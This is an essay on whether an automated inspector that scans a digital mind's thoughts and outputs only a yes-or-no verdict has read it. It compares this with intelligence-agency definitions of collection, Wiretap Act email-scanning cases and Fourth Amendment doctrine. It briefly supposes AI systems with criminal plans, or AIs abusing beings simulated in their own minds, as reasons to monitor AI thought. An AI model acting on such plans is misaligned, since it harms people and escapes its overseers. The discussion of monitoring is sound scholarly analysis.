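# Whether a machine that scans a mind and reports only a verdict has read it

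## The question and the argument that nobody has read anything

A digital mind is a mind that runs as a computation, such as an emulated human brain or an artificial intelligence (AI) with thoughts of its own. Every step of its thinking passes through hardware, and whoever controls that hardware can in principle record all of it, which nobody can do with a human brain. The privacy of digital minds raises a question similar to one that surveillance law already faces. Intelligence agencies and email companies run computers over enormous numbers of messages, and people look at very few of them. Some judges and scholars hold that only a person looking at the data can invade privacy, while others hold that the intrusion starts when the machine gathers or scans it. For digital minds, the question is whether anyone has read a mind if a machine goes through everything it thinks and reports only a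 yes or a no.

Suppose a digital mind runs on a company's servers. From noon until one o'clock, an inspector examines all of its processing, looking for a plan to commit a crime. The inspector then outputs "no", and nothing else leaves the machine. During that hour the mind may have composed half a song and gone over an old quarrel with a friend, but the people who receive the "no" learn about neither.

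The inspector is whatever system examines the mind. It might be a simple program that compares data with a list, a classifier (software trained on examples to sort its input into categories) or another mind. The scan is the inspector's automated examination, from obtaining the data to computing an answer. The verdict is the yes-or-no answer, the only thing the inspector discloses.

Emulations of human brains do not yet exist. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, define a whole-brain emulation as a computer-based system that mirrors the causal structure of a brain to a selected level of detail. They note that researchers have only recently begun to simulate, imperfectly, the whole brain of a nematode worm, which has 302 neurons. Experts still take the broader possibility of digital minds seriously. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed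 67 experts, whose median estimates were a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 20% chance that one would exist by 2030, though the sample probably overrepresents people who already found the idea likely or important. The survey defines a digital mind as having a capacity for subjective experience, but thoughts matter more than experience to the question of reading. A system that formed plans and felt nothing would fall outside the survey, but an inspector could still search its plans.

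Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, give two reasons for wanting such an inspector. AI systems with criminal intentions might be very dangerous and need close surveillance. An AI might also be able to create conscious beings inside its own mind and abuse them there, in which case protective rules may have to cover harms that occur entirely within the AI's "private thought". Such abuse might never show in the AI's outward behaviour, so monitoring that behaviour would not be enough.

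The case assumes that the mind has thoughts and that the inspector can find what it looks for. Both assumptions can be doubted. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) calls it highly controversial whether AI systems have minds, though *Artificial Persons* (2026) cites several recent arguments that they may have beliefs, desires and understanding. Chalmers also knew of no broad and reliable technique for finding out what an AI system believes or wants.

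### Five stages of a scan

Whether a scan counts as reading can depend on which stage of the scan or its aftermath is being considered. The European Court of Human Rights drew similar distinctions in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), a case about bulk interception, the mass capture of cross-border communications by intelligence services. It identified four stages: intercepting and initially retaining the communications, applying search terms such as an email address, having analysts examine the selected material, and later retaining and using the results. In that scheme, the computer's output determines which messages an analyst may open. For the digital mind, the output is the entire product, so it needs its own stage. The scan therefore has five stages: copying the data, processing it, issuing the verdict, keeping or deleting the data, and human review, in which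 a person looks at the scanned material. These need not happen in strict order, as the Court also said of its own four.

When the copying is complete, the company has a record of an hour's thought that nobody has looked at. Someone who photographs every page of a diary without taking in the words has not read the diary, and by that analogy the mind is still unread. The copying may be serious for other reasons. A complete enough record of a digital mind is a second instance of that mind, which someone could run, and Bostrom and Shulman remark that software piracy can be tantamount to kidnapping when the software is a digital mind.

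The processing is harder to classify, because the inspector must detect more than a topic to identify a plan correctly. Chalmers points out that a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active might be representing the instruction to kill humans or the instruction not to. Even an observer who knew the whole proposition would still need to know the system's attitude to it, since the system might believe it, want it or merely suppose it for the sake of argument. Suppose our digital mind spent part of the hour plotting a crime novel. An inspector that registered only the subject matter would output "yes", a false positive, meaning a positive verdict on a mind that lacks the thing sought. To output "no" reliably, it must distinguish a robbery plotted for a novel from one the mind intends to commit, which requires responding to much of what the mind is thinking and to its attitude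 to those thoughts. The inspector has therefore already read the mind if reading means extracting content, but not if reading requires a person who finds something out.

How much the inspector works out along the way depends on its design. At one extreme is what Chalmers calls thought logging, in which a system takes the facts about an AI's computation as input and lists the AI's beliefs, goals and other attitudes as they come and go. His toy log for a chess player records the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. An inspector could compile such a log for the whole hour, search it for crimes and output one word. A narrower design would resemble a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a network's internal activity to detect one thing. Chalmers describes probes that use the activity of a network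 trained on the board game Othello to decode whether a black tile is on a given square. A probe for criminal plans, if anyone could build one, might never form any description of the song or the quarrel. Both inspectors would output the same "no" at one o'clock, so anyone who thinks that only the first has read the mind must be judging by what happens inside the inspector.

The verdict is the first information about the mind that reaches people. If it is "no" and the inspector is accurate, they learn that the mind was not planning a crime between noon and one. This is a fact about the mind, but it reveals little, and few would say that someone who knows only this has read the mind. But from a "yes," people learn that the mind has a criminal plan, which is part of what it is thinking.

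The company then either deletes the recording, so that nobody can later use it to read the mind, or keeps it. If the company keeps it, a mind that is unread today may be read days later without another scan and without the mind doing anything. A promise that nobody has looked is therefore worth less than it seems unless someone can also say what happened to the data.

Human review is the clearest case of reading, although the reviewer will probably be reading a machine's interpretation. A person can read a letter as soon as they open it, but the recording of a digital mind is a vast quantity of numbers that software has to turn into anything like thoughts. If the interpretation is good, the reviewer comes to know what the mind was thinking, and it would be odd not to call that reading. Review will usually follow a "yes", so a false positive exposes an innocent mind to it. A mind that gets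 a "no" may also be reviewed, because an operator who wants to know how often the inspector misses real plans has to look into some of the minds it cleared.

The British government argued to the European Court of Human Rights that the only meaningful interference could have come when communications were selected for examination. The judges instead treated interception as a gradual process in which the right to respect for private life, Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, applies at every stage and the degree of interference grows as the process goes on. This approach fits reading less well than interference, because reading seems to need some point at which a reader takes something in. The five stages offer at least three places to put that point: the processing, the verdict and the human review.

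### The argument

The case for saying that nobody read the mind during the noon scan rests on three premises.

1. To read a mind, someone must come to know its thoughts.
2. The inspector is not a someone.
3. The people who receive the verdict do not learn the mind's thoughts.

Therefore nobody has read the mind.

The conclusion follows only if the inspector and the recipients of the verdict are the only possible readers. If a technician opens the recording at half past one, somebody else knows the thoughts and the argument no longer applies. The argument therefore covers only a scan that stops at the verdict, with the data deleted or out of everyone's reach. In that case it has real force, because much of what people fear from having their thoughts read is that somebody will then know them. After the "no" and the deletion, nobody can gossip about the quarrel, steal the song or think less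 of the mind for either.

Reading a mind has to involve more than processing it, even though in everyday speech a card reader reads a card. The company's servers process every one of the mind's thoughts simply by running it, so if processing were enough, a digital mind would be read by its own hardware for as long as it ran. Some further condition is needed, which is why the demand for a knower is more than a trick with words. Knowledge by someone is the obvious condition to propose, but another is that the thoughts be sorted by what they are about, which the inspector does and the servers don't. An opponent could accept that running a mind is not reading it and still hold that examining its thoughts for their meaning is, whether or not there is anybody in the inspector to know the result.

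The premise that the inspector is not a someone seems safest when the inspector is a list of forbidden words. The American judge Richard Posner turned this thought into a general principle, claiming that machine processing "cannot, as such, invade privacy" (quoted in Crooked Timber's *Posner forgets himself*, 2005). The premise is much less safe for a system that has to tell a plan from a plot for a novel. It looks plainly false for the inspector that Bostrom and Shulman propose, a digital mind that discards its memories of the inspection after reporting. We can't tell from the description of the noon scan which of these the company used. The argument may therefore succeed for one inspector and fail for another that gives exactly the same verdicts.

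The premise about the recipients is stronger when the answer is "no" than when it is "yes". This is a problem for anyone who hopes to approve a scan in advance on the ground that it will not be reading, because nobody knows which answer the inspector will give until it has finished.

### Reading, privacy and justification

Someone who accepts the argument that nobody read the mind still needs a further reason to conclude that nobody invaded its privacy, and another to conclude from this that the company has nothing to justify.

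Reading a mind and invading its privacy can occur separately. If the digital mind asks a friend to go through its last hour of thought and help it see why it is unhappy, the friend reads the mind and invades nothing. Privacy might also be violated without such a reading. Bostrom and Shulman imagine an AI that builds a detailed and accurate model of somebody's inner thoughts from their public behaviour, and they find it conceivable that the AI could violate privacy "merely by thinking". The AI has no access to the person's mind and need not tell anyone its results. They offer this as a tentative proposition and do not argue for it at length, so it is weak support on its own. Still, if the suggestion even makes sense, the fact that nobody was told does not by definition mean that no privacy was lost.

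An invasion of privacy also need not be wrong, all things considered. The European Court of Human Rights first asks whether there has been an interference, meaning a state act that touches a protected right and so needs justification. Only then does it ask whether the interference was in accordance with the law, pursued a legitimate aim and was necessary in a democratic society. Chalmers reasons in the same order about machines. He writes that few people think current AI systems have any privacy rights, but that thought logging might violate the rights of a future system that was conscious and fully rational. He adds that one would then have to weigh the violation against benefits to humans, such as preventing harm.

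Monitoring a mind could be wrong even if it leaves privacy intact. *AI as IA* (2025) considers devices that monitor how attentive employees or students are. According to the paper, it is unclear whether these devices infringe mental privacy, since a level of attention may not be the kind of mental state that deserves strict protection at school or at work. But compulsory monitoring might still violate cognitive liberty, the freedom from unwanted interference with one's neural processes. Bradley and Saad similarly include surveillance among the safety techniques in their story of an emulation named Emma, along with confinement and the modification of goals. They argue that her treatment is apt to be deeply wrong.

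Whether the noon scan was justified is a separate question from whether anyone read the song. Suppose a court had ordered the scan on strong evidence that the mind was planning a murder. The order would help to justify what the company did, but it would have no bearing on whether the inspector, or anyone else, had read the song.

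## Collection: when intelligence agencies say they have obtained information

American intelligence agencies have long had to decide when they have obtained, or "collected", somebody's message, because many of their duties to protect Americans' privacy begin then. Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981 and which still governs much American surveillance abroad, restricts how agencies collect, retain and disseminate information about Americans, but it never defines collection. Lee, Perlin and Schottenfeld (2019), in *Gathering Intelligence*, trace how the agencies supplied their own definitions in internal manuals, which differ from one another and have changed over time. The order's protections begin at collection, so an agency that defines collection as happening later also postpones its own oversight.

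### The 1982 rule

The US Department of Defense's *DoD 5240.1-R* (1982) defined collection for the military's intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. Under paragraph C2.2.1, information counted as collected "only when it has been received for use by an employee" of such an agency in the course of official duties. Data acquired by electronic means also had to be "processed into intelligible form" to count as collected.

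Suppose that Ana, an American in Chicago, emails her brother in Lisbon, and the NSA copies the traffic on the undersea cable carrying her message. Under the 1982 rule, the agency has not yet collected anything, even if it stores the encrypted data for a year. When a computer decrypts the email into readable text, it satisfies the condition about intelligible form, but no employee has received anything. A program might then search the text for a list of names, find none and go on to the next email. If both conditions are necessary, as the repeated "only when" implies, Ana's email becomes "collected" when an analyst receives the readable text for use, which may never happen if the program finds nothing. A reader could also take the sentence about electronic data as a complete rule, in which case the email is collected when the computer decrypts it.

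John Pike, a defence analyst, drew attention to the provision in 2006. He suggested that the rule would not have prohibited speech recognition software from creating records on Americans and searching them for patterns that might reveal terrorist cells (Aftergood, 2006, *When Is Intelligence Considered “Collected”?*).

The Defense Intelligence Agency, which is also under the regulation, had to teach its staff this vocabulary. The American Civil Liberties Union obtained the agency's law handbook through a lawsuit, and The Intercept published extracts. The handbook told staff to "adjust your vocabulary", because relying on "generic or commonly understood definitions" could mislead them. An army dictionary treated collection as gathering information, but the handbook described the regulation's version as "gathering, plus", where the plus was an affirmative act showing that an employee intended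 to use or keep the information. Staff could also hold information for up to six months, without it counting as collected, while they or their superiors worked out whether they were allowed to collect it. An analyst could therefore have Ana's email open on a screen before the agency had officially collected it. The handbook acknowledged in a footnote that what constitutes an intelligible form "may be somewhat problematic".

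### Clapper's library

In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data at all on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir", and then "not wittingly". Three months later Edward Snowden's leaks revealed that the NSA had been obtaining Americans' telephone records in bulk. Clapper later apologised to the Senate Intelligence Committee and called his answer clearly erroneous.

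Before the apology, he offered a different explanation in a television interview. He compared the agency's holdings to a huge electronic library, and said that to him, collecting Americans' data meant taking a book down, opening it and reading it. He said he had been thinking of looking at the Dewey Decimal numbers, the codes on the spines. By this account, an agency that stores people's letters has collected only the ones that somebody has read.

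Lee and colleagues connect the comparison with the NSA's 2011 directive, USSID 18, which put collection at a later stage than the 1982 regulation did. The directive used "interception" for acquiring a communication and processing it into intelligible form. Collection came afterwards, with the "intentional tasking or SELECTION" of particular communications for processing aimed at reporting or at keeping them on file. Lee and colleagues infer that the NSA seemed to require somebody to be reading the data, but the wording doesn't quite support that. The directive defined selection as inserting something like a telephone number or an email address into a "computer scan dictionary" to pick out messages of interest. A person had to choose the search term, but a computer could pick out the messages without anyone reading them.

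### Reasons for starting late

The handbook's phrase "gathering, plus" suggests a reason for the late threshold, although the extracts never state it. While Ana's email sits encrypted in storage, nobody can use it against her or tell whether it concerns an American or falls into a category the agency may keep, so the duties should attach when an employee can act on the information. The British government reasons similarly about bulk interception when it says that nothing meaningful happens before selection for examination.

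This reasoning works well for one example in the 1982 regulation, information that a cooperating source volunteers. If a stranger mails papers to an intelligence agency, it seems fair to wait until an employee accepts them before saying the agency has collected them. But the agency did nothing to get those papers, whereas it had to tap a cable to get Ana's email.

Critics mainly object that a late threshold leaves the gathering itself unregulated. The computer security writer Bruce Schneier is among those who have objected to the agencies' use of the word. Lee and colleagues give the example of encrypted data, which an agency could gather under the 1982 rule without having to follow any of the executive order's safeguards, such as limits on how long it could store the data.

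Taken literally, the complaint goes too far. The 1982 regulation defined electronic surveillance separately, as the "acquisition of a nonpublic communication by electronic means" without a party's consent, and restricted it under a separate procedure. That definition does not mention an employee or an intelligible form, so the NSA could have carried out electronic surveillance on Ana before it had collected her email. This may help explain why the government, when defending its warrantless wiretapping programme in 2006, did not simply argue that nothing had been collected, a question Pike himself raised that year. An internal definition of one word could not remove the restrictions on surveillance, especially those Congress had imposed by statute. The critics are right about the protections that did depend on collection, chiefly the limits on which information about Americans an agency may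 hold and for how long.

Evidence also suggests that the NSA could use an earlier threshold. At a public hearing in 2014, its general counsel, Rajesh De, discussed surveillance under Section 702, a statute that lets the agency target foreigners abroad. He said some people supposed that data the government had received did not yet count as collected or acquired, and he responded, "That is incorrect." Lee and colleagues point out that he seemed to be speaking only of that statute. If so, the agency was using one threshold for surveillance under an act of Congress and a later one under the executive order.

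### The 2016 manual

In August 2016 the Defense Department replaced the 1982 definition. The department explained in a fact sheet that information technology had changed what intelligence agencies could do and had raised new questions about privacy (Department of Defense, 2016). The definition in the new manual, DoDM 5240.01, begins, "Information is collected when it is received by a Defense Intelligence Component" (reproduced in NSA, *Annex A to Policy 12-3/Annotated DoDM 5240.01*, 2022). Under this definition, information can count as collected even if the agency doesn't keep it, no employee receives it, and it isn't in an intelligible form.

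Under this change, Ana's encrypted email counts as collected when the agency stores it, rather than when it reaches an analyst. Poplin (2016), in *Pentagon Releases New Procedures for Intelligence Collection*, counts the change among the most important in the manual, because the protections for information about Americans now apply on receipt, even if the agency obtained it incidentally while targeting someone else. The agency may hold such incidental information for up to five years while it decides whether to keep it permanently, or up to 25 years if it believed the target was outside the United States.

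The retention rules still use the old condition that information be intelligible. When it isn't, the retention period starts only once the agency has processed it into intelligible form. If the NSA has Ana's email but can't decrypt it, the email counts as collected, but its retention period has not started.

The manual's exclusions from collection also include information that "only momentarily passes through a computer system" of the agency and internet material that an employee views but does not copy, save, supplement or use. Robyn Greene of the Open Technology Institute, a policy group, objected to the first exclusion in Defense One's *There’s a Big Loophole in the Pentagon’s Guide to Eavesdropping*. She argued that it approved tapping internet cables on a scale that would sweep in Americans' messages, even if the agency held them only very briefly. A Pentagon spokesman replied that the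 new definition, including its exclusions, did not reduce the protections of the old one. That seems right, since data in transit were not "collected" under the 1982 definition either, but it doesn't answer Greene's objection that such data should be protected.

The definitions give the following results for an email that the agency copies in bulk and later searches, assuming both 1982 conditions are necessary.

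| What happens to Ana's email | 1982 regulation | NSA directive of 2011 | 2016 manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| It passes through an agency computer for a moment, still encrypted | Not collected | Not collected | Not collected |
| The agency stores it, still encrypted | Not collected | Not collected | Collected |
| Software turns it into readable text | Not collected until an employee receives it for use | "Intercepted", not collected | Already collected |
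| Software selects it for reporting or filing, using her brother's address | Not collected until an employee receives it for use | Collected | Already collected |
| An analyst receives it for use | Collected | Already collected | Already collected |

### Processing and querying

The NSA kept its 2011 directive after the 2016 change, so the matter remained unsettled there at first. In January 2021, the Department of Defense's *Procedures Governing the Conduct of DoD Intelligence Activities* (2021) added a signals-intelligence annex to the manual. The annex's glossary entry for collection refers the reader to the 2016 manual, so receipt now appears to be the test for signals intelligence under the executive order too. The annex also defines "bulk collection" as collecting data without discriminants such as search terms. The phrase would have made little sense under the 2011 directive, because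 collection under that directive began with selection.

The annex has separate provisions for processing and querying, which follow collection, though its glossary defines neither term. Processing is work done "to prepare data for analysis". Examples include decrypting information, labelling it so that analysts can work more efficiently, and converting it into "an intelligible form intended for human inspection". If processing retrieves the contents of communications for human inspection, the rules on querying apply. Those rules permit searches for foreign intelligence and a few other purposes. When a search term is likely to bring up Americans' communications, the query must be designed, as far as practicable, to avoid retrieving the irrelevant ones.

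Collection used to begin when a person read the material, but now that reading triggers a further set of duties. This keeps the sensible part of the argument for a late threshold, that a person who can look at Ana's email poses a risk to her that a stored copy doesn't, while recognizing that the earlier stages matter too. It also leaves a good deal of room for software. A program that labels every message by subject seems to be processing them, and the processing provisions don't depend on how much the program has to understand to do so. Patel (2026), in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, argues that using large language models in foreign intelligence surveillance erodes the rules that safeguard Americans' civil liberties.

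These definitions were still current in July 2026, when *DoW Manuals & Publications*, the official list from the Department of War (formerly the Defense Department), showed no changes to the manual or the annex. The U.S. Army's *Army Directive 2025-15 (Use of Publicly Available Information for Intelligence Activities)* (2025) applies the manual's distinction between viewing and copying to public material. Soldiers who view it are doing "research", and collection starts when they copy, save, supplement or use it. A soldier can therefore read a whole web page without collecting it, and the NSA can collect an encrypted email that nobody can read.

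### Intelligible to whom?

The protections in the manuals cover "U.S. persons", a category that includes citizens, permanent residents and some organisations, but not digital minds. Their definitions can still be applied to the noon scan, in which an inspector examines an hour of a mind's processing and outputs only "no".

Under the 1982 rule, copying the hour is not collection, because the recording consists of numbers that no employee could understand. If the inspector compiles a log of the mind's beliefs and goals before it answers, it has put the song and the quarrel into a form that a person could read, even if it deletes the log unseen. That meets the condition about intelligible form, and only the absence of an employee prevents collection. A narrow probe for criminal plans might go from the numbers to "no" without producing a word about the song, and would meet neither condition.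 With either inspector, the company has collected only the verdict.

This result supports the view that nobody has read the mind, but only if "intelligible" means intelligible to a human being. The annex makes that explicit for processing by referring to human inspection, but the 1982 definition does not. If a probe can reliably tell a real plan from the plot of a novel, the raw data were in a sense already intelligible to it and needed no conversion.

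The restriction to human readers also fits badly with the reason for having a late threshold. In 1982 it was reasonable to assume that data nobody could read were mostly data nobody could act on. An inspector lets a company act on data that nobody has read. If the answer is "yes", the company can shut the mind down because of thoughts the mind never put into words. If duties attach when someone can act on the data, they should already cover the thoughts behind the verdict, but under the 1982 definition the company has collected only the verdict.

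The 2016 definition avoids this difficulty, since an agency that receives a recording of the hour has collected all of it, whatever the inspector does next. But if the inspector works on the mind's activity as it happens and stores nothing, the company could argue that the thoughts "only momentarily" passed through its system. The exclusion for web pages lapses if an employee uses what they have viewed, but the exclusion for passing data has no such condition. One could reply that data do not *only* pass through a system if software examines them on the way. If that reply fails, the company could inspect every thought the mind has for years and collect only the verdicts.

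It is also hard to say when the company receives the thoughts of a mind that runs on the company's servers, because it has those thoughts before any inspector is switched on. The manual addresses a similar problem for an agency that hosts a database for several others. The host may tag and process the records, and access solely for that kind of work is not collection. Under the manual, then, collection depends on the purpose of access as well as on who holds the data. A rule for digital minds would also have to consider purpose, or the company would be collecting the mind's thoughts simply by keeping it running.

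## Interception: whether a computer that scans email has intercepted it

An email company, like the company that hosts a digital mind, holds the data before any scan begins. The intelligence agencies' manuals do not bind email companies. In the United States, the main federal limit on scanning messages in transit is the Wiretap Act, which Congress passed in 1968 and extended to email in 1986 through the Electronic Communications Privacy Act. The Wiretap Act generally prohibits anyone from intentionally intercepting a communication, and it lets the people affected sue.

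The dispute about scanning is over the definition of interception, which is the "aural or other acquisition of the contents" of a message with a device. *Wiretap Act (Title III)* quotes the statute's definition of contents as any information about the message's "substance, purport, or meaning". Suppose a program scans Ana's email to her brother, identifies its subject as their mother's illness, and keeps nothing. Acquiring something can mean getting hold of it, as a thief acquires a sealed letter, or taking it in, as someone acquires a piece of news. The program acquired Ana's email in the first sense, but no person acquired it in the second.

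Courts met a simpler version of this problem with tape recorders. In *United States v. Turk* (1976), the police had played a cassette they found in a car and heard a previously recorded telephone call. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that playing the tape was not a new interception. The judges reasoned that a hidden recorder acquires a conversation when it records it, so any interception was over before the police played the tape. The Justice Department's *Definition—"Intercept"*, an archived page from its manual for prosecutors, cites the case for the view that interception means acquiring a communication as it happens. On that view, a machine can intercept a conversation that nobody has yet heard. But a scan that keeps nothing differs from a tape recorder, because it leaves no recording for a person to play later.

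### Boyden's argument

The law professor Bruce Boyden thinks this difference is decisive. In *Can a Computer Intercept Your Email?* (2012), he argues that automated processing does not intercept a message if it leaves no record of the contents, because interception requires "at least the potential for human awareness of the contents". The hidden recorder meets this condition, but the scan of Ana's email does not.

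Boyden argues that the drafters of the 1986 law understood computer monitoring to be different in kind from human monitoring, so the Act's apparent requirement of a human does not merely reflect a failure in 1968 to imagine a computer sorting the mail. He adds that the Act's purpose and the way courts have interpreted it support the same reading. In his view, the threat that people will use personal information is what reduces privacy. He compares a computer scanning an email to a thermostat, which nobody would call a surveillance device even though it responds to the temperature of the house by triggering a switch that turns on the heat.

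Boyden accepts that scanning can do harm, but denies that the harm is to privacy. In his example, an internet provider scans an attachment for malicious software, the mail server explodes, and the sender loses years of stored emails. The loss resulted from a use of the message's contents, but any claim the sender has would be for negligence or breach of contract. The Wiretap Act is a poor remedy for such complaints because it penalises the intrusion itself, whatever harm follows. Boyden thinks such a law needs a clear trigger, which it would lose if every unwelcome use of information counted as a privacy harm.

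Boyden's argument covers sophisticated scanners as well as simple ones, although the comparison to a thermostat makes it seem limited to simple ones. The test is whether a person could become aware of the contents, so a program that kept no record would not intercept Ana's email, whether it followed every nuance or only checked for forbidden words. The thermostat comparison is persuasive for the word check, but for a more discerning program the argument has to rest on the claim about human use.

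The requirement that a scan leave no record is also stricter than it sounds. Boyden's examples of what a scan might detect include whether messages discuss the symptoms of particular diseases. If the program labels Ana's email as being about cancer and the company keeps the label, an employee can learn part of what she wrote without opening the email. The label is therefore probably a record of the email's contents. A "yes" from the inspector in the noon scan is the same sort of record. A "no" is less clear. It gives people some information about the mind's thoughts, but if that were enough, a virus scanner that reported a clean email would also have acquired the email's contents.

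### The Gmail ruling

A group of lawsuits against Google tested how the Act applies to scanning. From 2010, Gmail users and people who corresponded with them accused Google of scanning emails in transit to target advertisements and build user profiles. Ana could have been among them if she had written to her brother's Gmail address from another company's account, without accepting Google's terms. Judge Lucy Koh of the Northern District of California refused to dismiss the federal wiretap claim in *In re Google Inc. Gmail Litigation* (2013).

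Google raised two defences to that claim, but did not argue that a computer cannot intercept. The first was that equipment a communications provider uses "in the ordinary course of its business" is not a "device" under the Act, so using it is not interception. Koh reasoned that the word "ordinary" must limit this exception. She also pointed to a separate provision that lets providers intercept messages when necessary to deliver their service, which would be superfluous if they could already do anything that helped their business. She concluded that the exception covers only interceptions that facilitate the communication service or are incidental to it. The plaintiffs had alleged that Google scanned for advertising with separate equipment and could have run Gmail without that scanning.

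Koh drew on cases about employers who listen to employees' calls. In one, *Watkins v. L.M. Berry & Co.* (1983), an employer had overheard an employee discussing a job interview. The appeals court held that the employer had to stop listening as soon as she knew the call was personal, even if the rest interested her. A scan could follow a similar rule by stopping once it had classified a message. An inspector that must follow a whole hour of thought to rule out a criminal plan has no comparable stopping point.

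Google warned that a narrow exception would make it impossible to offer spam control or email search. Koh replied in a footnote that some of these features may be instrumental to providing email, and that a company can ask for consent to the others. Whether a scan is lawful therefore depends on its purpose. A spam filter and an advertising scanner might both go through every word of Ana's email without anyone looking at it, but on Koh's reading the exception may protect only the filter.

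A Senate report on the 1986 law gives some support to both Koh and Boyden. The senators wrote that providers may have to monitor transmissions to route and manage messages, and that these functions "do not involve humans listening in on voice conversations". They continued, "Accordingly, they are not prohibited." Koh took the passage to protect monitoring that a provider needs to run its service. But "accordingly" directly follows the remark about humans, which suggests that the absence of a listener was part of the senators' reason. Since they were discussing routing, the passage doesn't show they would have said the same about advertising.

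Google's other defence was consent, and under the federal Act one party's consent is enough. Koh found that Gmail's terms did not tell users that Google would intercept their emails to build profiles or target advertising. One clause let Google screen content, but it appeared to concern objectionable material. Another said advertisements might be based on stored information, which at most showed that Google was able to intercept messages, not that it would. She also rejected the argument that people like Ana consent simply by exchanging emails with a Gmail user.

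Koh had to take the plaintiffs' allegations as true at this stage, so she did not find that Google had broken the law. Magistrate Judge Paul Grewal, of the same court, soon applied the exception far more broadly than she had in another case about Google's use of customer data. JD Supra's *A House Divided* describes the disagreement.

In *When Robot Eyes Are Watching You*, Bankston and Stepanovich address the question that Google's defences avoided, and conclude that a robot reading your email is just as bad for privacy as a human reading it, and may be worse. They cite critics of scanning, who point out that robots work at much greater scale and speed than people and have perfect memories. Google and the NSA usually defend their scanning by citing strict limits on which emails people may look at, but Bankston and Stepanovich question whether those limits are enough.

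The objection about perfect memory does not apply to Boyden, who defends only scans that leave no record. The objection about scale is more serious. An agency that has to pay people to read letters must choose whose letters to open, but a computer can go through everybody's. Boyden could reply that a billion thermostats are no more a surveillance system than one is. That reply is weak when the machines can pick people out, because Ana can then attract attention even if nobody suspected her beforehand. Defenders of scanning, including Posner, respond that filters protect privacy by keeping people away from irrelevant messages. That is true compared with having people read every message, but no agency has enough readers to do that.

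### How the Gmail dispute ended

The Gmail cases ended without an appeals court deciding whether the scanning was interception. In March 2014 Koh refused to let the plaintiffs sue as a class, because the court would have had to examine whether each of them had consented. Most of the plaintiffs settled that May on undisclosed terms, according to Courthouse News' *Wiretap Claims Against Google Mostly Settled* (2014), and the case closed in July.

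Daniel Matera brought a second suit in 2015 on behalf of people who, like Ana, had never had an email account with Google. Google argued that he had suffered no concrete injury. In *Matera v. Google Inc.* (N.D. Cal. 2016), Koh found that the alleged scanning was closely related to older invasions of privacy that people could sue over, such as opening someone's private mail or tapping their telephone. The comparison supports Matera's right to sue, but it doesn't answer Boyden's argument, since a person who opens a letter can read it.

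The parties proposed a settlement in late 2016. Google would stop processing emails for advertising before the user could retrieve them, but would go on scanning them on its servers, as the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, pointed out in *Google Settles Wiretapping Suit, Shifts Scanning of Gmail Messages to Servers* (2016). The settlement would change only when the scan took place, which matters under a law about acquiring messages in transit, but the program would go through just as much of Ana's email. Koh rejected the proposal in March 2017, partly because its notice to the public did not clearly disclose that Google "intercepts, scans and analyzes" emails from people outside Gmail (Fortune, 2017).

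That June, Google announced that it would stop scanning consumer Gmail to personalise advertisements. Greene's announcement, *As G Suite gains traction in the enterprise* (2017), presented this as bringing the free service into line with the one for businesses. In February 2018, Koh approved a new settlement that barred Google from processing emails for advertising before delivery, and from using information from other automated pre-delivery scans for advertising (MLex, *Judge grants final approval to second settlement in Gmail privacy case*, 2018). Google continued to scan emails to block spam and phishing and to suggest replies (Privacy International, *Google ceases scanning email for ad targeting*).

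The timing of a scan would be just as awkward a test for digital minds. The Act's definition of an electronic communication covers almost any transfer of signals or data over a wire that affects interstate commerce. The signals of a mind running across data centres in two states might meet that definition, even if it is not obvious that thoughts are communications. An inspector that examined those signals in transit would then risk intercepting them, while one that searched a stored copy a second later might not, although both would examine the same thoughts.

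### When "nobody looked" protects the user

The users in the Gmail cases wanted a computer's scan to count as an intrusion, but in a case about police access to email, the user, Steven Warshak, was better off if it did not. The government had obtained his emails from his internet providers without a warrant. It argued, among other things, that users could not expect the contents of their emails to stay private because providers regularly screen them for viruses, spam and child pornography.

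In the Sixth Circuit's *Warshak v. United States* (2007), three judges said that a computer scanning millions of emails "does not invade an individual's content-based privacy interest" in them. They compared the screening to a post office checking packages for drugs or explosives without exposing the documents inside. If the scan had counted as the provider reading the emails, the government could have argued that Warshak had already given up his privacy. Tokson's *Automation and the Fourth Amendment* similarly distinguishes disclosure to automated equipment from exposure to human beings.

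The remark is not binding on any court. In 2008 the full Sixth Circuit vacated the panel's decision because it found that the dispute was not ripe. Warshak had already lost at trial, so the government was unlikely to search his email again, and the judges could not know the facts of any future search, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Sixth Circuit Hands Down En Banc Decision in Warshak v. United States* explains.

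Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist, had predicted in *The Court of Appeals and Email Privacy* (2007) that the distinction would become "increasingly fragile as technology improves". In *Computer Processing and the Law* (2009), he compared it with the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). The Court held that callers have no legitimate expectation of privacy in the numbers they dial. They would have had none if they had given the numbers to a human operator, and the justices saw no reason to decide differently because the telephone company had automated the job. Bellovin reversed the situation by imagining that the government used people instead of software to filter messages whose contents a warrant did not allow it to inspect. It is hard to see why automation should help the government here when it did not help the caller in *Smith*.

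Courts have faced this question more directly in cases about child sexual abuse images. Email and storage companies find known images by using hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file to serve as its fingerprint. Exact copies have the same hash. Even a tiny change normally produces a different one, although systems such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA can recognise altered copies. The company compares each file's hash with the hashes of images that people have already judged illegal. The computer can therefore identify a file without working out what it shows. In the United States, the company reports a match to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes it to the police.

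The appeals courts disagree about whether an officer may then open the file without a warrant. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches by the government, not by private companies. If a company has already searched something, officers may generally repeat the search without a warrant, as long as they don't go significantly further. The courts therefore have to decide whether opening the file goes significantly further than the hash match did.

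In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's filter matched one of four images attached to an email, and an analyst at the National Center opened the email and all four attachments. The Tenth Circuit treated the centre as an arm of the government and held that the analyst had gone beyond AOL's search, because the match had revealed nothing about the email's text or the other three images. The court did not decide how it would have ruled if the analyst had opened only the matching image.

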